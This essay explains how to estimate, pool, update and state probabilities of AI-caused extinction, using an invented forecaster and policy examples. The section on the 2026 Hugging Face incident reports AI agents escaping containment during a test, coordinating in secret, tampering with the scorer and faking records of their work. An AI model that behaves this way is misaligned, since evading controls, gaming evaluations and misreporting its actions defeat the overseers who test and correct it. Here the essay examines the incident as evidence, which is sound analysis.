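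The formula assumes that people started from 50% before seeing any evidence. If the five started instead from the 0.5% that Laplace's rule gives for 200 harmless technologies, the pooled estimate of 14% is far above their starting point. Their separate evidence then points towards danger, and the same correction raises the estimate to 48%. A forecaster who doesn't know where people started can't tell whether to adjust the estimate up or down. Since so many people learned about AI risk from the same few writers, their effective sample size is small, so d should be close to 1 and the correction should be slight. She would probably do better to leave the pooled estimate unchanged.

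### An illustration from start to finish

Marta and her numbers are invented. She wants to estimate the total probability that AI kills everyone by the end of 2100. She started from reference classes, worked through the argument and allowed for the chance that the argument is wrong, which gave her an independent impression of 30%.

She then collected estimates from two groups, converted them to her own event and date, and checked them for bias. The resulting estimates were 3% for one group and 20% for the other. She pooled them by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 8%.

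To combine the two, she chooses a weight w for herself and averages the log-odds, which amounts to

combined odds = (30/70)ʷ × (8/92)¹⁻ʷ

Equal weights give 16%. If she gives her own estimate one fifth of the weight, she gets 11%, and with four fifths she gets 24%. She settles on equal weights because she has studied the subject for years, but so have many of the people in the pool, and she has no record of being right about it.

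Marta can find out which input matters most by changing them one at a time:

| Input | Range she tries | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Way of pooling the two groups | geometric or arithmetic | 16% to 19% |
| Weight on herself | one fifth to four fifths | 11% to 24% |
| Her own impression | 15% to 60% | 11% to 27% |
| Whose estimates go into the pool | 0.38% to 20% | 4% to 25% |

The bottom row matters most. Its lower end is the superforecasters' median from the 2022 tournament, and its upper end is the estimate she would get by using only the more worried of her two groups. Deciding whether superforecasters count as experts on AI would change her estimate more than finding the right exponent for extremizing. If her own impression varied as much as Carlsmith's, which ranged from 1% to 40% on inputs he found plausible, the combined estimate would range from 3% to 19%, and she should work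 on the argument first.

### Updating

When something new happens, Marta updates her estimate using Bayes' rule. She estimates how probable the event was if AI will cause extinction by 2100 and how probable it was if AI won't, then divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio. She multiplies her odds by this ratio. A ratio of 2 raises her estimate from 16% to 28%, and a ratio of one half lowers it from 16% to 9%. The multiplication is easy, but people who agree on the facts of an event can still disagree about the two probabilities.

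### The Hugging Face incident as evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

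Ajeya Cotra helped to investigate the attack for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. She has written down what she expected to find, which few people do. She had thought that a few agents had broken out separately, that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Cotra reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Most of the attackers were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own task to help the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done.

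The incident feels to Cotra like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, but nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. Her list of mistaken expectations is better evidence, because she had underestimated the agents on every point. Still, her surprise shows only that she had thought the event unlikely. It should raise her estimate of takeover only if she thinks the event was even less likely in a world where AI turns out safe.

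In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander calls such an event the "most bog-standard possible expectation" and finds it hard to understand people who changed their minds because of it. He is as worried as before, which is consistent, because an event that someone was already sure would happen can't change their estimate much. If Marta had been 97% sure of an incident like this, her 16% estimate could rise to at most 0.16 ÷ 0.97, or 16.5%.

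Sceptics also think they would have expected the incident, but for a different reason. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that OpenAI neglected basic engineering that would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomy lets the company avoid responsibility. *What if We're Already “Solving” Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) compares the tests to removing the seatbelts and airbags from cars, crashing them, and concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. If weak controls fully explain the incident, it was equally likely whether or not AI is going to kill anyone, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

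Unlike the cars in a crash test, the agents got out. Weak controls explain how, but not why hundreds of agents cooperated and faked records once they could. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that they communicated in secret, broke instructions and covered up cheating. It adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. So the sceptics' disagreement with Cotra is partly about the word "volition". Marta needs to know how often systems trained in this way will behave like this when more is at stake, whether or not that behaviour counts as volition.

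The design of the test makes that harder to judge. According to a critic quoted in Astral Codex Ten, the test accepted only one solution to each problem and didn't tell the agent which one. An honest agent could solve a problem and still fail, so tampering with the scoring was the surest way to get a good mark. A sceptic can blame the tampering on the test, but Alexander draws the more worrying conclusion that if companies train their models on problems with the same flaw, the models learn that cheating works.

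Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who is worried about misaligned AI, warned others who share that worry against claiming too much from the incident. He suspected that some of the models had received no alignment training, in which case the incident couldn't show that such training fails. OpenAI's phrase "reduced safeguards" doesn't settle whether they received it, because the phrase could refer to filters that block hacking requests. Shlegeris also doubted that alignment training would have fixed the problem.

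In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen lists three possible updates from the incident and calls their net effect indeterminate. The incident came sooner and was more dramatic than he expected, which is a reason to worry more. A Chinese model seemed to do fine at defending Hugging Face, and nobody seems to have been harmed, which are both reasons to worry less. Alexander replies that the Chinese model defended nothing, since Hugging Face used it to study the attack after the agents had got what they wanted. He compares the lack of harm to a cancer whose first symptom is only a mild cough. People who expect disaster and people who don't would both predict that an early incident would do little damage, so its harmlessness has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

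People's response to the incidents of 2026 may be better evidence for optimism. The Effective Altruism Forum post *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* argues against the idea that nobody would heed a warning until it was too late. Its author lowers the estimate somewhat because AI companies and officials reacted to the incidents, but doubts that developers could catch a rogue superintelligence in time.

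None of these writers gives the two probabilities needed to calculate the ratio, so the table uses invented values to show how much the result depends on how the event is described.

| What Marta takes the evidence to be | Probability if the risk is real | Probability if it isn't | Ratio | Her 16% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with few safeguards, told to hack, hacked the wrong target | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 18% |
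| Hundreds of agents organized in secret and faked records | 40% | 10% | 4 | 43% |
| A harmless incident frightened companies and governments into acting | 50% | 70% | 0.7 | 12% |

The top two rows describe the same event, so she can't multiply their ratios. The fuller description is better because it leaves out less of what she knows. But she should distrust the 40% and the 10%, since she chose them after reading Cotra.

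The incident is mainly evidence about whether AI systems will have dangerous goals, which is one step on the way to extinction, so she should update her probability for that step. If she gave it 50% and the incident doubles its odds, it rises to 67%. If nothing else in her argument changes, her total then rises by a third, from 16% to 21%. Doubling the odds of extinction itself would give 28%, which is too high.

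### Paul Christiano's change of view

Forecasters seldom publish updates with both numbers and reasons. Christiano did so when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he "now" believes there is a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His all-things-considered estimate was 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

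He gave two main reasons. First, AI may soon automate AI research, which could lead to superintelligence within months of full automation. Second, companies train agents to maximize reward, and it had long seemed possible in theory that this would make them seek power and cover their tracks. He thinks recent incidents show that this is "not just a theoretical possibility".

In 2023, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with no calendar date. The 15% covers only three years, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean he has become less worried. He could have reached it from the 22% just by expecting powerful AI much sooner. His first reason is about timing and his second is about alignment, and he doesn't say how much of the change comes from each.

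Marta has to convert his numbers from loss of control to extinction before she adds them to her pool. If about half of takeovers kill most people, as he thought in 2023, his 15% becomes a 7.5% chance of most people dying within three years, and a lower chance of everyone dying.

She should also ask how much of Christiano's update is new to her. He cites the recent incidents, and if she has already raised her estimate because of the Hugging Face incident, she shouldn't raise it again because it alarmed him. His judgement about automated research may still add something, and so may his willingness to state it, since a new director has reasons to write softly. On LessWrong, one reader mocked him for softening his tone further, while another found the post stark by his standards.

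By November he sounded more alarmed. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said the risk over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). His earlier estimate of 4% also fits that description, since it is closer to 10% than to 1% when odds are compared by ratio. Better evidence of a rise is that he described two "large updates" about speed within two months. One came from AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and the other from reports by Anthropic and METR that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

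That month he also gave a series of lectures, reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). In them, he compares the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if people build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can. He expects people to be more careful than that, and hopes the real probability is much lower. He adds that no such number is based on a quantitative model or reference class.

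### Why expected updates cancel out

Marta can't reasonably expect her estimate to rise. If she did, she would already have a reason to raise it. Her present estimate has to equal the average of her possible future ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

P(risk) = P(event) × P(risk if the event happens) + P(no event) × P(risk if it doesn't)

Suppose she gives a 20% chance to another serious incident within a year, and would raise her estimate from 16% to 28% if it happened. Then she has to lower her estimate to 13% if the year passes without one, because 0.20 × 28% + 0.80 × 13% = 16%. People who say that an incident has alarmed them rarely report being reassured by months without one.

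Carlsmith applies this to people who aren't worried. Someone whose estimate is 1% should think it less than 50% likely that her estimate will ever reach 2%, and less than 10% likely that it will ever reach 10%. If she suspects that a few more years of progress will frighten her, her current estimate is too low.

A forecaster should be suspicious if her estimate keeps moving in the same direction. She may be reacting too little to each new piece of evidence, in which case she should move straight to the estimate she expects to reach. She may also be counting the same evidence again each time someone repeats it, or drifting towards her friends' views. Christiano says the most obvious way he has been wrong is that AI moved far faster than he anticipated, and that this was already true a year earlier. A forecaster with that record should ask whether her current forecast still underestimates the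 pace of progress.

Steady movement can also be reasonable. Carlsmith thinks some sensible people with low estimates should expect to become more worried, if the small risk they see depends on something likely but uncertain. Suppose Marta's 16% came from an 80% chance of superintelligence and a 20% risk if it arrives. She would then have an 80% chance of rising to 20% and a 20% chance of falling to about zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the 4-point rise and the 16-point fall cancel out. Her estimate would still probably creep upwards over the years. This wouldn't justify a climb to 60%, because the arrival of superintelligence alone would take her only to 20%.

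### Common errors

**Counting evidence in the impression and again in the pool.** Suppose Marta's estimate from the arguments alone was 45%, and she lowered it to 30% because most experts disagreed. Pooling the 30% with those experts' estimates counts their disagreement twice. She should have pooled the 45%, which gives 21% instead of 16%.

News causes the same problem. If evidence doubles everyone's odds, Marta's impression goes from 30% to 46% and the pool from 8% to 15%. These combine to 28%, the same result as doubling the combined odds once. If she updates both inputs and then doubles the combined odds as well, she reaches 44%. To avoid this, she needs to check the date of every estimate in the pool. The researchers who answered in December 2024 can't have allowed for an attack in July 2026, but a colleague she asked last week probably has.

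**Mixing conditional estimates with totals distorts the result.** If Marta's 30% assumed superintelligence by 2100, and she gives that a 70% chance, her total is about 21%, and the combined estimate falls from 16% to 13%. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is easy to misuse this way because it assumes that people build AI as fast as they can. It doesn't belong in a pool with his 15%, and the difference between the two doesn't mean he more than tripled his estimate.

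**Anchoring on 10%.** The researchers' median is 10%, Hinton's range starts there, Hubinger said "more than" 10%, and 241 language models converged on it. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. 10% is also a comfortable answer, because people can give it and sound concerned without sounding extreme. Marta can check for anchoring by working in odds and converting to a probability only at the end. If her inputs give 16% and she wants to lower it to 10%, she should look for a reason that would still persuade her if the familiar number were 20%.

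## Stating the number and deciding what may rest on it

Marta can use her 16% for her own decisions, such as whether to change careers, but it doesn't follow that a government may use the number to restrict what other people do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies and other private decision makers may find such forecasts helpful, and object only to their use in public policy.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

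*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials therefore owe an explanation to the people a restriction burdens. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, the people who lost out could ask why. It wouldn't be enough to answer that a forecaster put the risk at 10%, unless the forecaster could explain that number. Nobody would accept a forecast that aliens had an 80% chance of landing within ten years without a similar explanation.

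A good track record can't replace an explanation, because mistakes about rare events barely affect forecasters' scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably with the Brier score that the first is better.

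In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also worry about how officials will use such estimates. Even a 1% chance of losing billions of lives is such a large expected loss that almost any measure to prevent it looks worthwhile, including halting AI development. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. They would rather governments chose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

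The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that the numbers are useful. He recalls planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been accurate, but they hadn't thought about whether people would do that computing on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Harford questions whether swapping estimates of p(doom) is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI. He also points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy. For example, Louis XI of France planned to execute his astrologer and asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer saved himself by answering that he would die three days before the king.

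Harford's mainframe story is a good argument against giving only a total probability, but a weaker one against an estimate like Carlsmith's, which sets out how the catastrophe would happen and so lets people discuss more than the percentage.

### What refusing a number leaves undecided

People who reject the numbers still judge the risk. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says predictions about AI are all over the place "because we are clueless". Yet she thinks the superforecasters, at 0.38%, are probably closer to the truth than a group that put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity at 30.5%. That is a judgement of probability, and it presumably affects which policies she would support.

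Narayanan and Kapoor make one too when they tell governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions are likely to increase the risk. A reader commented beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

Vague words can hide a disagreement that numbers would expose. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives an example. People are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050 and also very unlikely to reach the Andromeda Galaxy by then, but reaching Andromeda would require overturning known physics. Without percentages, a person has to invent more and more phrases to distinguish such cases.

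Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story to show that people interpret the same number very differently. They would reserve the label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. But the story also supports Alexander, because the number revealed the disagreement. If Khan had only called herself an optimist, Narayanan and Kapoor might have thought she agreed with them.

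Doing nothing can also imply a probability. Suppose a law would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of extinction, and the government will normally spend up to $1 million to save a life. The law is worth its cost if it saves at least 10,000 lives on average. With 8.2 billion people alive, that means lowering the risk by about one in 820,000. A government that rejects the law because of its cost is therefore acting as if the risk were below about one in 410,000, or as if the law wouldn't work.

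Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom, and that a court can acquit a man without claiming he is probably innocent. That is fair, but societies choose a standard of proof by comparing the harm of a wrongful conviction with the harm of a wrongful acquittal, and no one could correct a mistake that ended in extinction. Better forecasting won't settle how much certainty a state needs before it acts, because that is a question about politics and values.

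Their argument works best against an official who cites a survey's median to justify a costly ban. It is much weaker against one who sets out the steps, defends each and adds a number so that critics can see where they disagree. They partly accept this, since they want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only totals.

### Ranges

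A single figure doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Alexander notes that 50% is the right probability of heads both for a fair coin and for a coin weighted in an unknown direction. He thinks this is fine because people can ask how much evidence there is. A forecaster can give a range so that they don't have to ask.

One way to state the risk is as a distribution, which gives a probability to each possible level of risk. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but prefers to present a distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

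Such a distribution matters most when people can learn something before they act. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, so her overall estimate is about 10%. If she has to decide today whether to build superintelligence, she should treat this like any other 10%. But if a year of experiments could show which risk is the real one, they would be extremely valuable, because she could go ahead if it was 0.1% and stop if it was 20%. The experiments would not have this value if every expert already knew the risk was exactly 10%.

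A forecaster who can't justify any weights can use imprecise probabilities instead. She gives her credence as a range, say 2% to 30%, without treating any figure in it as more likely than another. This may be more honest than giving a single figure, and she can still use it to make some decisions. For example, she can support a safety measure that is worth taking at every probability in the range.

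If the measure is worthwhile only above 7%, she can't tell from her range whether to take it. She could act on the top of the range to be safe, but then the most alarmed opinion she considers reasonable would determine her decision. If she acted on the bottom, the least alarmed one would determine it.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes another way to separate what people know from what they don't. His example is a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

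- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One side out of six certainly has a star, so your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, or 17%.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after you remove the evidence against it. Two sides certainly have no star, so the plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
- **Probability**, if you judge only by the sides you have seen, is 1/3, or 33%.

In general, let C be the evidence for a catastrophe, N the evidence against it and I the ignorance that remains, with the three adding up to 1. Then

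belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

If you had seen all six sides, I would be zero and the three answers would be the same.

In September 2026, Hinton said that a 10% chance of extinction within ten years was "not an unreasonable estimate". He gave no figures for C, N and I, so the table shows three things he could have meant.

| What he could have meant | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
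|---|---|---|---|---|
| He knows everything relevant, and it comes to 10% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| He knows a fifth of what is relevant, and nine-tenths of that points to survival | 2% | 18% | 80% | 82% |
| He has some evidence for extinction and none against it | 10% | 0% | 90% | 100% |

He also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, which rules out the top row and fits the other two. An official who took him to mean the top row would treat AI as a gamble with known odds, while one who took him to mean the middle row would have good reason to pay for research. Lohn suggests finding out which row is right by also asking how strong the evidence is that this will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

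The answers can also show what two people disagree about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI alone, the worried group's first estimate was about 250 times the sceptics'. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against it and the worried group thought they had hardly any. In that case, the two groups should have been examining the reasons to expect survival instead of spending time on more arguments for catastrophe. Nobody asked them the extra questions, so we don't know whether this was so.

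The method has drawbacks. The formula for probability gives 100% on the bottom row of the table, because 0.10 / (0.10 + 0) = 1, even though the expert in that row has only weak evidence. Even for the die, the 33% depends on assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Laplace's rule would give each hidden side a 2/5 chance of having a star, which raises the total probability to 37%.

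Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose one expert says 15% and another, independently, says 20%. If both mean that they don't know about the rest, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If both mean that the rest is evidence of safety, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Another rule, which counts conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable.

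An official with a belief of 2% and a plausibility of 82% also has to choose a figure in that range to act on. If she acts on plausibility, she will have to prepare for every disaster that nobody has ruled out. If she acts on belief, she will ignore new dangers until the evidence is strong, which may be too late. Any figure she picks in between will work much like a probability. The two extra questions are worth asking because the answers show her how much she would be guessing, but she still has to make the decision herself.

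### Decisions that depend on the number

Many decisions are the same over a wide range of estimates. A reader of Hanania's essay argues that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, since in either case people should try to lower the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Suppose a $100 billion safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 2%, the programme would save 16 million lives on average, at about $6,000 each, and if it is 17%, 139 million lives, at about $700 each. Rich countries routinely spend far more than either amount to prevent one death.

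The programme's value depends on how much it lowers the risk. Gowers points out that a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. This holds whether the risk starts at 2% or at 17%. An official considering such a programme should therefore spend less time on the level of risk and more on whether the programme would work, a question forecasters are seldom asked.

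The difference between a 10% and a 95% risk of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence is much more important. At 10%, safeguards that cut the odds of extinction by slightly more than half would bring the risk down to 5%. At 95%, the same safeguards would leave it at about 90%, and getting down to 5% would mean cutting the odds by a factor of 361. Someone who estimates 10% can reasonably argue for building superintelligence with better safeguards, if she thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk, while someone who estimates 95% should argue against building it until people understand far more than they do now. Both could support the same safety research and still disagree about a ban.

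Private decisions have thresholds too. The Irish Times asks whether it's worth paying into a pension if there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. It is, because a 10% chance of never collecting reduces the expected value of saving by only about a tenth, and many people already face a similar chance of dying before they retire. At 95%, paying in would be hard to justify.

### A year's delay

A government that doesn't want a ban could still delay superintelligence by a year, but whether that is worthwhile depends on what people lose by waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and a superintelligence that went well might prevent most of those deaths. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only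 people who already exist are counted.

A much simpler model than his shows how the trade-off works. Assume that:

- only people alive today count, and all of them count equally
- 0.75% of them die each year, which is about 60 million people
- a superintelligence that goes well ends death immediately
- waiting a year changes the risk only by giving people more time to make AI safe.

Let p be the risk of extinction if people build superintelligence now, d the amount by which a year's delay lowers it, and m the share of people who die during that year. Building now saves a share 1 − p of everyone on average, while waiting saves (1 − m)(1 − p + d). Waiting is better if

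d > (1 − p) × m / (1 − m)

| Risk if people build it now | Smallest reduction that justifies a year's delay | Share of the risk this removes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.74 percentage points | 37% |
| 10% | 0.68 percentage points | 7% |
| 17% | 0.63 percentage points | 4% |
| 95% | 0.04 percentage points | 0.04% |

Estimates of 2% and 17% lead to similar decisions about a safety programme but perhaps not about a delay. At 2%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if the work done in that year removes more than a third of the risk, which seems a lot to hope for. At 17%, the work would have to remove only about a twenty-seventh. If a year's work would remove a tenth of the risk, however large the risk is, waiting is worthwhile above about 7%, so a forecaster whose range runs from 2% to 30% can't say whether to wait.

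The assumptions overstate the case for speed, since hardly anyone expects AI to end death overnight. Counting future people also strengthens the case for delay. With ten future people for every person alive today, the break-even at 10% falls from 0.68 to about 0.06 percentage points. But a delay could raise the risk if only careful developers waited.

Bostrom's own models in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* are more detailed, and for many inputs the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. In the version he posted on a forum, he warns that he left out other factors that affect which timeline would be best overall. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of this disagreement is about whose lives to count, so Bostrom and his critics could agree on p and still disagree about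 whether to wait.

### Forecasts that already count on regulation

A low forecast isn't always an argument against regulation. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that governments will regulate AI strictly, with a 1% risk of extinction if they do and 15% if they don't. Her total is

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 15% = 3.8%

A senator who reads "3.8%" and votes against the regulation because the risk is low has misused the forecast. To decide how to vote, he needs to compare the 15% risk if the regulation fails with the 1% risk if it passes, and he can't get either figure from the 3.8% total.

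A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor makes the same point about asteroids. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, so a forecast that allowed for their efforts might be close to zero. Cancelling the deflection because of that forecast would be absurd.

When forecasters estimate the risk from asteroids, they can leave out human efforts to prevent an impact. This may not be possible for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them, and no clear line separates that work from protection against extinction. But a senator considering a law can ask for estimates of the risk with and without it, and doesn't need to know what the risk would be if nobody tried to prevent extinction.

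Anyone who asks a forecaster how a strict law would affect the risk has to word the question carefully. Governments are more likely to pass such a law after a frightening accident, so the worlds with strict laws may also be the ones where AI has proved most dangerous. A forecaster who imagines those worlds may give a high figure even if the law helps. It's better to ask how the risk would change if a particular parliament passed the law next month and everything else stayed the same.

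We don't know how many published forecasts already allow for regulation, since forecasters rarely say. But the Harvard survey asked about AI that companies develop largely unimpeded, so it would be a mistake to quote its answers as the total risk.

### A model statement

Besides the event, date and condition, a good statement of an estimate gives the range, how far it rests on other people's views, and what would change it. Marta should also round her 16%, because her inputs don't justify the second digit. She might write:

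> "As of October 2026, I think there is about a 15% chance that AI kills every human by the end of 2100, given the regulation I expect. I get this by multiplying a 70% chance that someone builds superintelligence by then by a roughly one-in-five chance of extinction if they do. Inputs I find plausible give totals from 4% to 27%. From the arguments alone I would estimate 30%, but I give half the weight to other people's estimates, which average about 8%. I would go above 20% if independent testers found that systems trained to be safe still seek power when they think nobody is watching, and below 10% if several years of such tests on much stronger systems found no such behavior."
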